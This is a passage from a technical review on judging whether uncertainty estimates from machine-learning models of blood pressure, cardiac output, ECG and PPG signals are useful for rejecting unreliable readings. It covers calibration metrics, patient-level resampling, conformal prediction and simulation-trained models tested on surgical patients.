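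To test the stronger claim, one divides the measurements into bins of similar uncertainty and averages the error within each bin, without including the bins below it. Pairing the ten readings gives averages of 2.5, 5.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 21 mmHg. The averages rise at every step, and the theory guarantees no more than that. But two readings per bin are too few to prove anything, and one reading accounts for most of the final increase. Binned errors need intervals that show how much they might have differed with other patients.

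### Resampling patients

Such intervals usually come from the bootstrap, which draws items at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new one in which some items appear several times and others not at all. It recomputes the result, repeats this a thousand times or more, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The choice of what counts as an item matters a great deal. Moulaeifard and colleagues drew ten-second segments, to match their other measures, which also treat each segment as one item. Their main test set has 57,600 segments from only 144 patients, 400 from each.

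Segments from one patient resemble each other. If the algorithm reads too low in a patient with stiff arteries, it probably does so in most of that patient's 400 segments, so the 400 errors provide much less evidence than 400 independent ones would. For averages, the effective number of segments is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of segments per patient and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two segments from the same patient. With m = 400 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is about 41. The 57,600 segments then provide as much information as about 1,400 independent ones, and a confidence interval computed by resampling individual segments is about six times too narrow. The distortion is usually smaller when two models are compared on the same segments, because a difficult patient tends to raise the errors of both.

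The remedy is to resample patients, taking all of a patient's segments each time that patient is drawn, and to recompute the bins or the whole curve for each resample. If error still rises across the bins in nearly every resample, the trend probably does not depend on a few people. Alshamlan intended to resample by patient but could not do so for the classifier, because the image collection has no patient identifiers. Alshamlan therefore describes the intervals as conditional on the images being independent, which nobody has verified.

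The error bars of Manduchi and colleagues show the spread over five training runs of the same model. They indicate how much the result depends on the random start of training, but not how much it would vary with a different group of patients.

Resampling patients does not solve a second problem, which is that differences between patients can create a trend that exists within none of them. In this invented example, two patients each have four readings:

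| | Uncertainties (mmHg) | Errors (mmHg) | Correlation within the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5, 3, 3, 5 | 0 |
| Patient B | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 16, 12, 12, 16 | 0 |

Pooling all eight readings gives a correlation of 0.92 between uncertainty and error, but only because both are higher on average for patient B. A threshold of 10 mmHg would show every reading from patient A and none from patient B. This would spare patient B some large errors, but it would not help a nurse tell when patient B's sensor has come loose, because the uncertainty does not separate that patient's good readings from the bad ones.

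To find out whether error rises with uncertainty within patients or only between them, one can draw a curve for each patient, or subtract each patient's average uncertainty and average error from the individual values before looking for a relation. Both methods require patients with many readings of varying quality. Pooling the readings may also hide a relation that holds within every patient if the uncertainties are on different scales in different patients.

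Pooling models raises the same difficulty. The Pap smear study trained five classifiers, each on a different part of the data, and adjusted each one's confidence separately. It reports both the average area under the five curves and the area under a single pooled curve, and warns that these can differ appreciably because the same confidence may not mean the same thing for different classifiers.

### Ranking and calibration

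The risk-coverage curve uses uncertainties only to rank the measurements, so it tests the ranking but not calibration. Calibration is the agreement between the stated uncertainties and the size of the errors.

Suppose that the model's standard deviations for the ten readings are 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, 6 and 7 mmHg. They are far too small for errors of up to 30 mmHg. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) corrects such a model by multiplying every standard deviation by one number s, for which it gives a formula:

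s = √(average of error² / σ²)

For the ten readings, s is 2.35, so every variance grows by a factor of 5.5. The standard deviations then range from 3.5 to 16.5 mmHg, but their order doesn't change, so the curve doesn't either. A fixed threshold of 12 mmHg would accept all ten readings under the original model but reject the two most uncertain under the corrected one, which lowers coverage from 100% to 80% on the same curve. The 30 mmHg error accounts for 45% of the sum that determines s, so in a small set one bad reading can widen the uncertainty of all the others.

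Researchers make such corrections after training, on a separate set of recordings. In regression, as Moulaeifard and colleagues apply it, temperature scaling rescales all variances together, as in the example. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a curve that converts each predicted variance into the squared error typical of it, and the only constraint is that the curve never goes down. It can therefore increase small variances a lot and large ones hardly at all, but it can't reverse the order of any two measurements, though it can tie them where the curve is flat.

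Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for rejection because it replaces all the confidence scores within a range with a single value, and the system must then choose among the tied cases at random. They treat isotonic regression as preserving the order of the scores, but it also creates ties wherever its curve is flat.

In classification, temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. With two categories, this preserves the ranking of predictions by confidence, but with three or more it can reverse it. If one recording has scores of 1, 0 and −10 and another has 2, 0 and 0, their highest probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79. With T = 2 these become 0.62 and 0.58, so the prediction for the first recording now has the higher confidence. Such reversals bring small gains at best. When Rabanser and Papernot tested networks that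 sort photographs into 100 categories, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the distance to the oracle almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced that distance the most, because averaging their predictions changes which images the system accepts first.

Uncertainties can just as easily be calibrated without ranking the readings by error. The root-mean-square error of the ten readings is 11.7 mmHg. If a model assigned an uncertainty of 11.7 mmHg to every reading, the uncertainties would match the typical size of its errors but give no basis for choosing which reading to withhold. Its risk-coverage curve would be the flat line of random rejection.

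### Measures of calibration

The simplest check compares the average predicted variance with the average squared error over a whole test set, but it is weak. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) points out that uncertainties that are too large can cancel others that are too small. In an extreme case, a model reports an uncertainty of 15 mmHg for readings whose errors are typically 5 mmHg, and 5 mmHg for an equal number whose errors are typically 15 mmHg. The average variance and the average squared error are then both 125 mmHg², so the model passes the check even though the readings it reports as more uncertain have the smaller errors.

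The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) avoids this by making the comparison within bins of similar uncertainty. For each bin one computes the root of the mean variance (RMV) and the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which should be equal:

ENCE = average over the bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) makes a similar comparison without taking roots or dividing by the uncertainty, and weights each bin by the share of measurements in it:

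UCE = sum over the bins of (share of measurements) × |mean variance − mean squared error|

A third measure, the Winkler score, judges an interval from L to U that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α:

Winkler score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true value lies outside the interval)

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05 and each mmHg by which the true value falls outside the interval adds 40 points to the score. An interval from 110 to 150 mmHg scores 40 if the true pressure is 130, but 280 if it is 156. An interval from 100 to 160 scores 60 in both cases. Lower scores are better, so narrow intervals do best as long as they contain the true value. Moulaeifard and colleagues average the score over intervals of one and two standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

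The next table shows these measures for the ten readings before and after the correction. Each bin contains two readings, and the 95% interval uses two standard deviations.

| | Original uncertainties | Multiplied by 2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (mmHg) | 5.15 | 5.15 |
| ENCE | 1.15 | 0.28 |
| UCE (mmHg²) | 120 | 77 |
| Winkler score (mmHg) | 95.6 | 43.8 |
| True values inside the interval | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

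Every measure of calibration improves, but the curve does not change. The ENCE falls by three quarters and the UCE by only about a third, because the pair containing the 30 mmHg error makes up 75% of the corrected UCE but 35% of the corrected ENCE. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) note this sensitivity of the UCE to outliers in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*. When they compared the measures commonly used for regression, different measures often gave contradictory results for the same model, which would let researchers pick whichever one shows success. They found the ENCE among the most dependable.

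Even so, an ENCE cannot be interpreted on its own. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* shows that even a perfectly calibrated model has an ENCE above zero, and that this value depends on the size of the dataset and the number of bins. With normally distributed errors, chance alone produces an ENCE of about 0.06 when each bin holds 100 independent measurements and about 0.18 when each holds ten. ENCE is therefore better suited to comparing models on the same data, with the same bins, than to certifying that a single model is well calibrated.

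Like calibration in general, the ENCE does not test whether a model's uncertainties differ between cases. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) observes that a model with the same uncertainty for every case can have an ENCE of zero, and proposes a combined measure that also accounts for how widely the uncertainties vary.

Interval coverage, the share of true values inside the intervals, is an even weaker check. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) cites a proof that a calibration error based on coverage can be zero even when the predictions have no statistical relation to the true values. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) illustrates the problem on artificial data by comparing random uncertainties with uncertainties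 that a network had learned almost perfectly. After a standard correction of the intervals, the interval-based check barely distinguished the two, while a plot of RMSE against RMV in each bin separated them easily.

For classification, the usual measure is the expected calibration error. It groups answers into bins by their stated probability and averages the difference between that probability and the share of right answers, so answers given a probability of 0.75 should be right 75% of the time. Some studies instead report a UCE, which in classification compares the average entropy in each bin with the error rate. Because entropy and error rate are different quantities, even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a nonzero UCE. If it always gives its answer a probability of 0.9, it is wrong 10% of the time but its entropy is 0.33, so its UCE is 0.23.

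When Bench and colleagues tested atrial fibrillation detection, isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error of one network with Monte Carlo dropout from 0.071 to 0.048 but raised its UCE from 0.046 to 0.124. They attribute such contradictions to the mismatch between entropy and error rate, so a poor UCE in classification is only weak evidence against a model.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

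Conformal prediction uses the errors on a separate calibration set to set the width of intervals so that they reach a chosen coverage. Moulaeifard and colleagues use a version that divides each calibration error by the model's standard deviation and finds a ratio that enough of the measurements stay below. If the ten readings are the calibration set, the ratios run from 1.3 to 5. For 80% intervals, the method takes the ninth smallest ratio, 2.4, rather than the eighth, to allow for the small size of the set. A new reading with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg therefore gets an interval of ±12 mmHg. A finite 95% interval would need at least 19 calibration readings.

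The method guarantees that new intervals will contain the true value at least 80% of the time on average. This holds even for a bad model and requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed. De Jong and colleagues explain that a poor uncertainty score still achieves the guaranteed coverage, but its answers are uninformative. In classification, where the method returns a set of diagnoses instead of an interval, the set may contain most of the possible diagnoses every time.

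The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new measurement with any measurement in the calibration set would not change the probabilities. A new type of sensor breaks this condition. Strictly speaking, a new patient also breaks it if the calibration set contains many segments from each of a few people. Moulaeifard and colleagues calibrated on 16,200 segments from 45 patients, and the segments of a 46th patient will resemble each other more than they resemble the calibration segments.

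The more serious limit for rejection is that the guarantee applies to all measurements together, not to the subset a system shows. Suppose that 90% intervals contain the true value for 96% of the readings from most patients, but for only 66% of those from patients with stiff arteries, who supply a fifth of the readings. Overall interval coverage is then 90%, as guaranteed. If the patients with stiff arteries have clean signals, a system that rejects the noisiest 40% of readings will reject only readings from the other patients, and interval coverage among the readings it shows will fall to 86%. The method also doesn't improve the choice of which readings to reject, because it multiplies every standard deviation by the same ratio. The ranking of readings by uncertainty stays the same, so the risk-coverage curve is unchanged.

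### Accuracy-coverage plots and error detection

In classification, many researchers plot accuracy instead of error. The accuracy-coverage curve is the risk-coverage curve turned upside down, since accuracy is 1 minus the share of wrong answers. If a classifier is right in a fraction *a* of cases, an oracle can keep accuracy at 100% until coverage reaches *a*, and at any higher coverage *c* the accuracy is *a*/*c*. With 80% accuracy overall, the best possible accuracy at 90% coverage is 89%.

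The alternative is to treat uncertainty as a diagnostic test for wrong answers. Its quality is measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A useless uncertainty scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC measures only this ranking, and Traub and colleagues object that it ignores how good the classifier is. A model that is wrong in 30% of cases can have a higher AUROC than one that is wrong in 3%, and still give patients many more wrong answers at the same coverage.

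De Jong and colleagues raise a different objection, based on an experiment with noisy ECGs. A classifier sometimes guesses correctly from a recording that contains almost no information. Its uncertainty should be high in such cases, but an evaluation that counts only right and wrong answers treats that high uncertainty as a mistake, and so underestimates the value of rejection.

Suppose a two-category classifier correctly classifies 98% of 800 clean recordings and, by chance, half of 200 recordings that are pure noise. An ideal uncertainty measure flags exactly the 200 noisy recordings. It looks mediocre as an error detector because it catches 100 of the 116 wrong answers, but half of the recordings it flags were classified correctly, and its AUROC is about 0.87. On the accuracy-coverage plot, rejecting the flagged recordings raises accuracy from 88.4% to 98% at 80% coverage.

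The objection is sound, but it also applies to some of what researchers infer from accuracy-coverage plots. The oracle would keep the 100 lucky guesses and reach 100% accuracy at 80% coverage, so an ideal uncertainty estimate appears to fall two percentage points short. Rabanser and Papernot treat this kind of noise as a separate, irreducible part of the gap to the oracle. Using the plain curve to compare two models on the same recordings avoids this problem.

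De Jong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against coverage over all thresholds to describe how a system with rejection would behave. They recommend separate AUROCs for the diagnosis and the rejection to find out which of the two needs work. They illustrate the plot with two classifiers of EEGs recorded while people imagined moving. The two were about equally accurate with no rejection, but one gained more accuracy as coverage fell, which a comparison at full coverage would have missed.

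## A model trained on simulated circulation and tested on surgical patients

The most accurate ways to measure cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute, are invasive and can cause serious complications, so few recordings come with a trustworthy value. Manduchi and colleagues, at Apple and ETH Zürich, therefore trained a model on simulated patients, whose cardiac output they knew exactly. They then tested the model on people undergoing surgery, and concluded that its error rises with its uncertainty and that this supports automatically rejecting unusable measurements.

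Manduchi and colleagues posted the study as a preprint on 23 December 2024, and no journal version seems to have followed. Palumbo, Saengkyongam and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, still cited the preprint in *Hybrid Modeling of Photoplethysmography for Non-invasive Monitoring of Cardiovascular Parameters* (November 2025), as did Maeda, Nakano and colleagues in *Impact of Multiple Non-Invasive Biosignals on Cardiovascular Biomarker Estimation via Simulation-Based Inference* (September 2026).

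The model estimates heart rate, cardiac output, systemic vascular resistance and left ventricular ejection time. Vascular resistance is roughly the drop in pressure from the arteries to the veins divided by the cardiac output. Ejection time is how long the heart pumps blood out during each beat. The input is eight seconds of either the arterial pressure waveform at the wrist or PPG from a finger.

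### Virtual subjects and their waveforms

The simulator computes how each pulse travels through the 116 largest arteries. For every position z along an artery and every time t, it calculates the flow Q, the pressure P and the artery's cross-sectional area A from two conservation laws:

∂A/∂t + ∂Q/∂z = 0

∂Q/∂t + ∂(αQ²/A)/∂z + (A/ρ) ∂P/∂z = −2(μ/ρ)(γ + 2) Q/A

The first equation expresses conservation of mass, so a stretch of artery widens when more blood enters than leaves. The second expresses conservation of momentum, in which pressure differences accelerate the blood and friction slows it. Here ρ is the blood's density, μ is its viscosity, and α and γ describe how its speed varies across the artery. A third equation links pressure to area through the stiffness of the artery wall. The simulator reduces the heart to a flow curve with five parameters, and the small vessels beyond the arteries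 to simple units that resist flow and store blood. Much of this design comes from *Modeling arterial pulse waves in healthy aging* (2019), which describes a database of simulated healthy adults.

Manduchi and colleagues created 80,000 virtual subjects aged 25 to 75. They drew height, heart rate, stroke volume (the blood pumped per beat) and two other features of the flow curve from uniform distributions, which make unusual values as likely as common ones. They calculated ejection time using a formula with randomly varied coefficients. At 70 beats per minute and 70 ml per beat, it gives about 255 milliseconds, plus or minus a random offset of up to 40. They then discarded subjects with a diastolic pressure above 120 mmHg or a systolic pressure outside the range from 60 to 200 mmHg, which left 32,246 subjects (40%). These subjects determine the model's prior distribution, and their average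 may differ from that of surgical patients.

The simulator produces a single heartbeat, so the researchers repeated it to make a longer signal and cut out eight seconds from a random starting point. The beats in a simulated segment are therefore identical before the researchers add noise, whereas real beats vary, especially in patients with an irregular rhythm.

Manduchi and colleagues added Gaussian noise and red noise to random stretches of 80% of the waveforms. Gaussian noise is independent from one moment to the next, while red noise fluctuates slowly and resembles baseline drift. They drew the intensities from an exponential distribution, so mild noise was more common than severe noise. They also flipped 30% of the waveforms. They then filtered all the signals to keep frequencies between 0.5 and 10 hertz, and later applied the same filter to the real recordings. The filter also removes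 the constant part of each signal, which is the average pressure. This probably makes vascular resistance harder to estimate, since resistance depends on that average.

### Learning the posterior distribution

Nobody can apply Bayes' theorem directly to this simulator, because calculating the likelihood of a waveform would mean averaging over every combination of artery lengths, stiffnesses and noise that could have produced the waveform. Simulation-based inference is a family of methods that learn from runs of the simulator instead. Manduchi and colleagues used neural posterior estimation, which trains a network to output the posterior distribution directly. For N simulated subjects with true values φᵢ and waveforms xᵢ, training maximises

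(1/N) Σ log p(φᵢ | xᵢ)

where p(φᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability density that the network assigns to the true values after receiving the waveform. A narrow distribution in the right place gives a high value, and a narrow one in the wrong place gives a very low one. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, the maximum is the correct posterior distribution for the simulated world.

The density comes from a normalizing flow, an invertible function f that converts the quantities of interest into standard normal variables z:

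log p(φ | x) = log p(z) + log |J|, with z = f(φ; x)

J is the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much f stretches or compresses the space around φ. In the simplest case, with one quantity and z = (φ − μ(x))/σ(x), J is 1/σ(x) and maximising this expression is the same as minimising the Gaussian loss of a network that predicts a mean and a variance. Manduchi and colleagues chained three such steps, each of which shifts and scales one quantity by amounts that can depend on the others. The resulting distribution can be skewed or have several peaks, and it can represent dependence between quantities. A convolutional network compresses the waveform's 1,000 samples to 90 numbers, which the flow receives together with the subject's age. Drawing random values of z and running f backwards gives samples from the posterior distribution. Their mean is the estimate and their standard deviation is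 the predictive uncertainty.

### Calibration on simulated signals

The researchers trained one version of the model on arterial waveforms without added noise, a second with the random noise described above, and a third with noise fixed at the highest level. They tested all three on simulated signals over a range of noise levels. A credible interval is a range that holds a given share of the posterior probability, and if the model is well calibrated, it should contain the same share of the true values. The researchers measured calibration error as the difference between these two shares, averaged over all probabilities. The error is 0 for perfect calibration and at most 0.5. A model whose bell-shaped posterior distributions were all half as wide as they should be would score about 0.20.

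The version trained on clean signals failed on noisy ones, and the version trained on heavy noise did worse on clean signals. The version trained on random noise was well calibrated at nearly every noise level, though its calibration for cardiac output worsened slightly when the noise was stronger than the signal. A network therefore has to learn from examples to give higher uncertainty for noisy signals. Manduchi and colleagues used the version trained on random noise for everything that followed.

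As the noise fell, the model's 68% and 95% credible intervals narrowed considerably for all the quantities. Arterial waveforms gave narrower intervals than PPG for cardiac output and vascular resistance. Heart rate was the easiest to determine from either signal, except under very heavy noise. Because calibration held at separate noise levels, the narrower intervals went with smaller errors. A correct posterior distribution should behave this way, but the simulator had generated both the training and test signals.

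### Heart rate, cardiac output and vascular resistance in patients

The real recordings came from VitalDB, a public collection from patients who had non-cardiac surgery at Seoul National University Hospital. The test set contained 10,348 eight-second waveforms from 49 patients, an average of 211 waveforms, or 28 minutes, per patient. Another 25,086 waveforms from 148 patients were used to train and tune comparison models.

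The model trained on simulations estimated patients' heart rate well, with small errors and high correlations. For cardiac output, the correlation over time between estimated and recorded values was above 0.7 in most patients. The relative error was in line with the benchmark of about 30% that the researchers give for existing monitors. They nevertheless concluded that the model could follow the trend in cardiac output but not predict its absolute value. Its estimates of vascular resistance followed trends less closely and had a larger bias. All results were worse with PPG than with arterial waveforms.

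Palumbo and colleagues later rebuilt the simulated data, retrained nearly the same model, and tested it on 128 patients from VitalDB. Their results quantify this pattern. The models in both rows of the table were trained only on simulations, and the correlations are averages over patients.

| Input | Measure | Heart rate | Cardiac output | Vascular resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial waveform | Correlation over time | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
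| Arterial waveform | Average absolute error | 0.8 beats/min | 1.27 L/min | 413 dyn·s/cm⁵ |
| PPG | Correlation over time | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| PPG | Average absolute error | 3.0 beats/min | 1.55 L/min | 557 dyn·s/cm⁵ |

An error of 1.27 L/min is about a quarter of a typical resting cardiac output of 5 L/min. Palumbo and colleagues smoothed both the estimates and the reference values over about two minutes before correlating them. Smoothing suits a study of trends, but it averages out the errors in single segments that rejection is meant to detect.

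Trends are easier to estimate than absolute values for a physical reason. *HIPNO* (Pan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simpler standard model of the circulation, in which arteries have a resistance and a compliance (how readily they stretch to store blood). It proved that multiplying flow and compliance by any number, and dividing the resistances by the same number, leaves the pressure waveform unchanged. A patient who pumps 4 L/min can therefore have the same pressure trace as one who pumps 8 L/min through arteries with twice the compliance and half the resistance. If a patient's compliance stays roughly constant during the operation, changes in flow still appear in the waveform, but their absolute scale has to come from other information. The proof does not cover the more detailed 116-artery simulator, though a similar ambiguity probably affects it.

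A correct posterior distribution would include this ambiguity and be wide even for a perfect signal. But the simulator assumes a particular relation between age and arterial stiffness, which narrows the range of plausible outputs. If a patient does not fit that relation, the estimate may be biased in every segment while the standard deviation is no larger than usual.

### Error and the rejection threshold

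Manduchi and colleagues plotted the average error of predictions whose standard deviation was below each threshold, separately for heart rate, cardiac output and vascular resistance. The average error fell as they lowered the threshold. Because the plot is cumulative, it cannot confirm that error always rises with the standard deviation. Something other than noisy signals could also explain the fall.

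Differences between patients could also produce this effect. With only 49 patients, a few with persistently large errors and high uncertainty could account for all of it. If the errors of segments from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the 10,348 segments would provide about as much information on the average error as 98 independent ones.

Absolute errors also tend to grow with the quantity being estimated. If every cardiac output were wrong by about a quarter, the error would be 1 L/min at an output of 4 L/min and 2 L/min at an output of 8 L/min, and a well-trained model's uncertainties would grow in proportion. Lowering the uncertainty threshold would then reduce the average error by rejecting high cardiac outputs, whether or not their signals were noisy. The same applies to vascular resistance. Dividing both the error and the standard deviation by the estimate would test this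 explanation. Manduchi and colleagues use relative errors elsewhere, but this plot shows absolute errors.

The reference measurements are also a problem. Manduchi and colleagues note that VitalDB's vascular resistances come from the EV1000 monitor, whose accuracy other researchers have questioned. The work they cite evaluated the monitor's cardiac output during liver transplants, so the doubt extends to cardiac output. Pan and colleagues found that VitalDB's cardiac outputs came from several types of monitor and decided that they were not a uniform, independent standard. Some of these monitors calculate cardiac output from the arterial pressure waveform, the same signal that the model receives. A disturbance in the arterial line could therefore corrupt both the estimate and the reference, and the difference between them would no longer measure the model's error. The monitors also record a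 value only about once a minute, so about seven consecutive segments may share one reference.

Most of these difficulties do not apply to heart rate. Its reference is simple, its errors do not depend on an unknown scale, and high uncertainty plausibly means that the beats are hard to detect. Manduchi and colleagues plotted randomly chosen segments with high heart-rate uncertainty, and most were very noisy or had shapes that the simulator cannot produce. They suggest that some of the unusual shapes come from diseases such as aortic regurgitation, in which blood leaks back into the heart. Rejecting those segments might be prudent, but it would withhold estimates from sick patients whose signals may be good.

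The examples cannot show how often rejection is right. Nobody labelled the segments as usable or unusable, so the share of bad segments that a threshold would catch and the share of good ones it would discard are unknown. Examining the most uncertain segments also misses the dangerous cases, in which the signal is bad but the model is confident. Finding those would require checking the uncertainty of the segments with the largest errors, or of segments that experts had judged unusable.

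Before the test, the researchers removed much of the worst data, including waveforms with missing values, implausible extremes, abrupt jumps, or a number of peaks inconsistent with the expected range of heart rates. This makes the result more impressive in one respect, because the remaining errors were ones that simple checks had missed. But the study does not show how the model would perform on a monitor's raw output, which would include the kinds of signal that these checks removed. It also did not compare rejection by uncertainty with a stricter version of the same checks, which might have lowered the error just as much.

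Palumbo and colleagues returned to rejection with a model for PPG, the signal that matters most for wearable devices. They trained one network on 333,690 paired recordings from intensive care to generate plausible arterial waveforms from a PPG segment, and a second on simulations to estimate the patient's circulation from those waveforms. For each PPG segment, they generated ten waveforms and drew 20 samples from the posterior distribution for each. They used the standard deviation of all 200 samples as the uncertainty, which therefore reflects uncertainty about both the waveform and the patient's circulation. The average correlation for cardiac output was 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the earlier PPG method. They did not relate uncertainty to error. Their evidence on rejection is that the 12 segments with the highest heart-rate uncertainty look noisy and the 12 with the lowest look clean.

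### From simulated patients to real ones

An earlier study by the same group suggests that conclusions drawn from simulations about what a signal reveals can be badly wrong. In *Simulation-based Inference for Cardiovascular Models*, Wehenkel, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) used an existing set of 4,374 simulated healthy adults and added only Gaussian noise, at five levels. They tested heart rate and ejection time on 547 intensive-care patients, with one measurement from each. To limit the mismatch with the simulated population, they kept only heart rates from 60 to 90 beats per minute and ejection times from 230 to 330 milliseconds.

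The model's heart rate predictions transferred to the real patients, but its error for ejection time was close to that of a guess from age and heart rate alone. Some correlation remained, so the waveform carried a little extra information. The reference ejection times were estimated by signal processing, which may account for part of the error.

In simulation, cleaner signals gave narrower intervals and smaller errors. On real patients, however, the models trained with the most noise estimated ejection time best, and errors in heart rate also fell as the training noise increased. A likely reason is that noise hides the fine details of the waveform, which the simulator reproduces poorly, so the network has to rely on coarser features that the simulator reproduces well. A model trained on clean simulations can therefore be more confident but less accurate. Although this result compares different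 models rather than measurements by one model, it is a strong reason not to judge uncertainty by simulated results.

Wehenkel and colleagues distinguish a wrong prior from a wrong likelihood. Their prior was wrong because they simulated healthy adults, unlike the patients, but this matters little for heart rate because the waveform almost determines it. A wrong likelihood, meaning that the simulator produces the wrong waveform for a given patient, is harder to deal with. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that even a moderate mismatch can harm both the accuracy and the calibration of neural posteriors. Longer training does not fix this, because it can converge without giving accurate posteriors when the simulator is wrong, according to *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025).

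The precursor also found that the posterior distribution for resistance and ejection time from finger PPG had more than one peak in about half of the simulated test subjects. A standard deviation describes such a distribution poorly. In the 2024 study, the posterior distributions for real arterial waveforms had a single peak, so the standard deviation was a reasonable basis for rejection.

A small number of real patients with known values can narrow the gap. Manduchi and colleagues continued training their model on simulated and VitalDB recordings, weighted equally. They adjusted only the part that reads the waveform and left the normalizing flow unchanged. With only a few patients, this gave higher correlations and smaller errors than training on simulations or VitalDB alone. However, the plot of error against the rejection threshold covers only the model trained on simulations alone, so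 it remains unknown whether the further training makes uncertainty more or less useful.

Other methods try to include the gap between simulated and real recordings in the uncertainty. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2025) builds on one such method, RoPE. RoPE starts from a few real recordings with known values and runs the simulator at those values to create a simulated twin of each. A network then learns to represent each real recording and its twin in the same way. For new recordings, RoPE measures which simulated signals they resemble and mixes the posterior distributions of those signals, so a recording that resembles many different simulations equally well gets a wide distribution. RoPE needs a whole batch of new recordings, and the result for one patient can change with the others in the batch, which is awkward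 for a bedside monitor. Senouf and colleagues trained a network that handles each recording separately, and they report accuracy and calibration that match or surpass RoPE's.

More signals might also help. Maeda and colleagues, at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, added ballistocardiography, which records the body's tiny movements as the heart ejects blood. They simulated 10,000 sets of parameters with a model that included the heart's chambers and the circulation through the lungs, and estimated 13 quantities. The credible intervals for all five quantities they compared were narrowest when PPG, arterial waveform and ballistocardiogram were used together. In one example, a distribution with several peaks became one with a single peak.

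Calibration did not always improve with precision. The average gap between nominal and actual interval coverage for cardiac output fell from 0.052 with PPG alone to 0.031 with all three signals, but for mean arterial pressure it rose from 0.068 to 0.086. Maeda and colleagues suggest that the extra information may make the posterior distribution too narrow, so that the predicted uncertainty is too low. If so, using a fixed rejection threshold would mean accepting more estimates than their errors justify.

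Maeda and colleagues found in simulations that PPG alone explained 93.5% of the variance in cardiac output, and all three signals together explained 99.9%. They tested no real patients, and the body geometry behind their ballistocardiograms came from a single person. When Palumbo and colleagues tested a simulation-trained PPG model on surgical patients, its estimates of cardiac output were off by 1.55 L/min on average.

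## Experiments with added noise and separate signal filters

Nobody had labelled Manduchi and colleagues' surgical recordings as usable or unusable, so their test could not show how often the model was confident about a bad signal. Researchers can avoid this problem by damaging good signals themselves. They take a clean recording x with a known diagnosis, add a noise signal n, and give the model the sum

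y = x + αn

The factor α sets the signal-to-noise ratio. In decibels, this ratio is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the signal's power divided by the noise's power. At 20 dB the signal has 100 times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −6 dB the noise has about four times the power of the signal. If rejection by uncertainty works, the model's uncertainty and error should rise together as the ratio falls.

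Many ECG experiments take their noise from PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, based on 1984 work by Moody, Muldrow and Mark. Physically active volunteers wore ordinary ECG electrodes on their limbs, in positions where the heartbeat did not show. Three half-hour recordings capture baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion separately. Electrode motion is the most troublesome because it can look like an ectopic beat (a heartbeat that starts in the wrong place) and simple filters cannot remove it. The database also contains two clean ECGs with this noise added at six signal-to-noise ratios, from 24 to −6 dB. Their beat labels come from the clean originals, so they are correct even where the noise makes the trace unreadable.

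The experimenter knows that the added noise caused any change in the output, because the two versions of a recording are otherwise identical. Comparing versions of the same recording also prevents a few patients with difficult recordings from creating the trend, as they can when researchers pool recordings from different people.

Added noise may not resemble real artefacts. An electrode that falls off removes the heartbeat from the trace rather than adding noise to it. Climbing stairs raises the heart rate as well as making the trace noisier, but an ECG recorded lying down still shows a resting heart after a researcher adds noise to it. Experiments that use the same 90 minutes of recorded noise also share any peculiarities of those recordings. Researchers had no such recordings for arterial pressure. *Artificial arterial blood pressure artifact models* describes searching intensive-care data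 for typical faults and writing programs to imitate six of them.

Many experiments with added noise do not test uncertainty, even when the model outputs it. Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection*, compared 11 uncertainty methods on ECGs with white noise at 9.6 to 23.5 dB. They reported the F1 score at each noise level, which combines the share of atrial fibrillation detected with the share of detections that are correct. They did not report whether uncertainty rose with noise, and they tested rejection separately. Ashhad, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG*, used noise from the stress test database but also measured only classification performance.

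*The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) measured calibration under four types of noise for two classifiers of heart murmurs. Ensembles had a slightly lower expected calibration error than Monte Carlo dropout for one classifier (0.314 against 0.328) and a slightly higher one for the other (0.222 against 0.210). All four errors were large, and they differed far more between classifiers than between uncertainty methods.

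### Error without uncertainty

Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, tested directly whether uncertainty rises with error. They simulated the PPG signals as well as the artefacts because real wrist recordings often already contain artefacts. They generated 20,000 signals of 25 seconds, half with atrial fibrillation, and added artefacts of four types and three lengths, which gave 260,000 signals in all. The simulated artefacts imitated ones the group had extracted from real wrist recordings.

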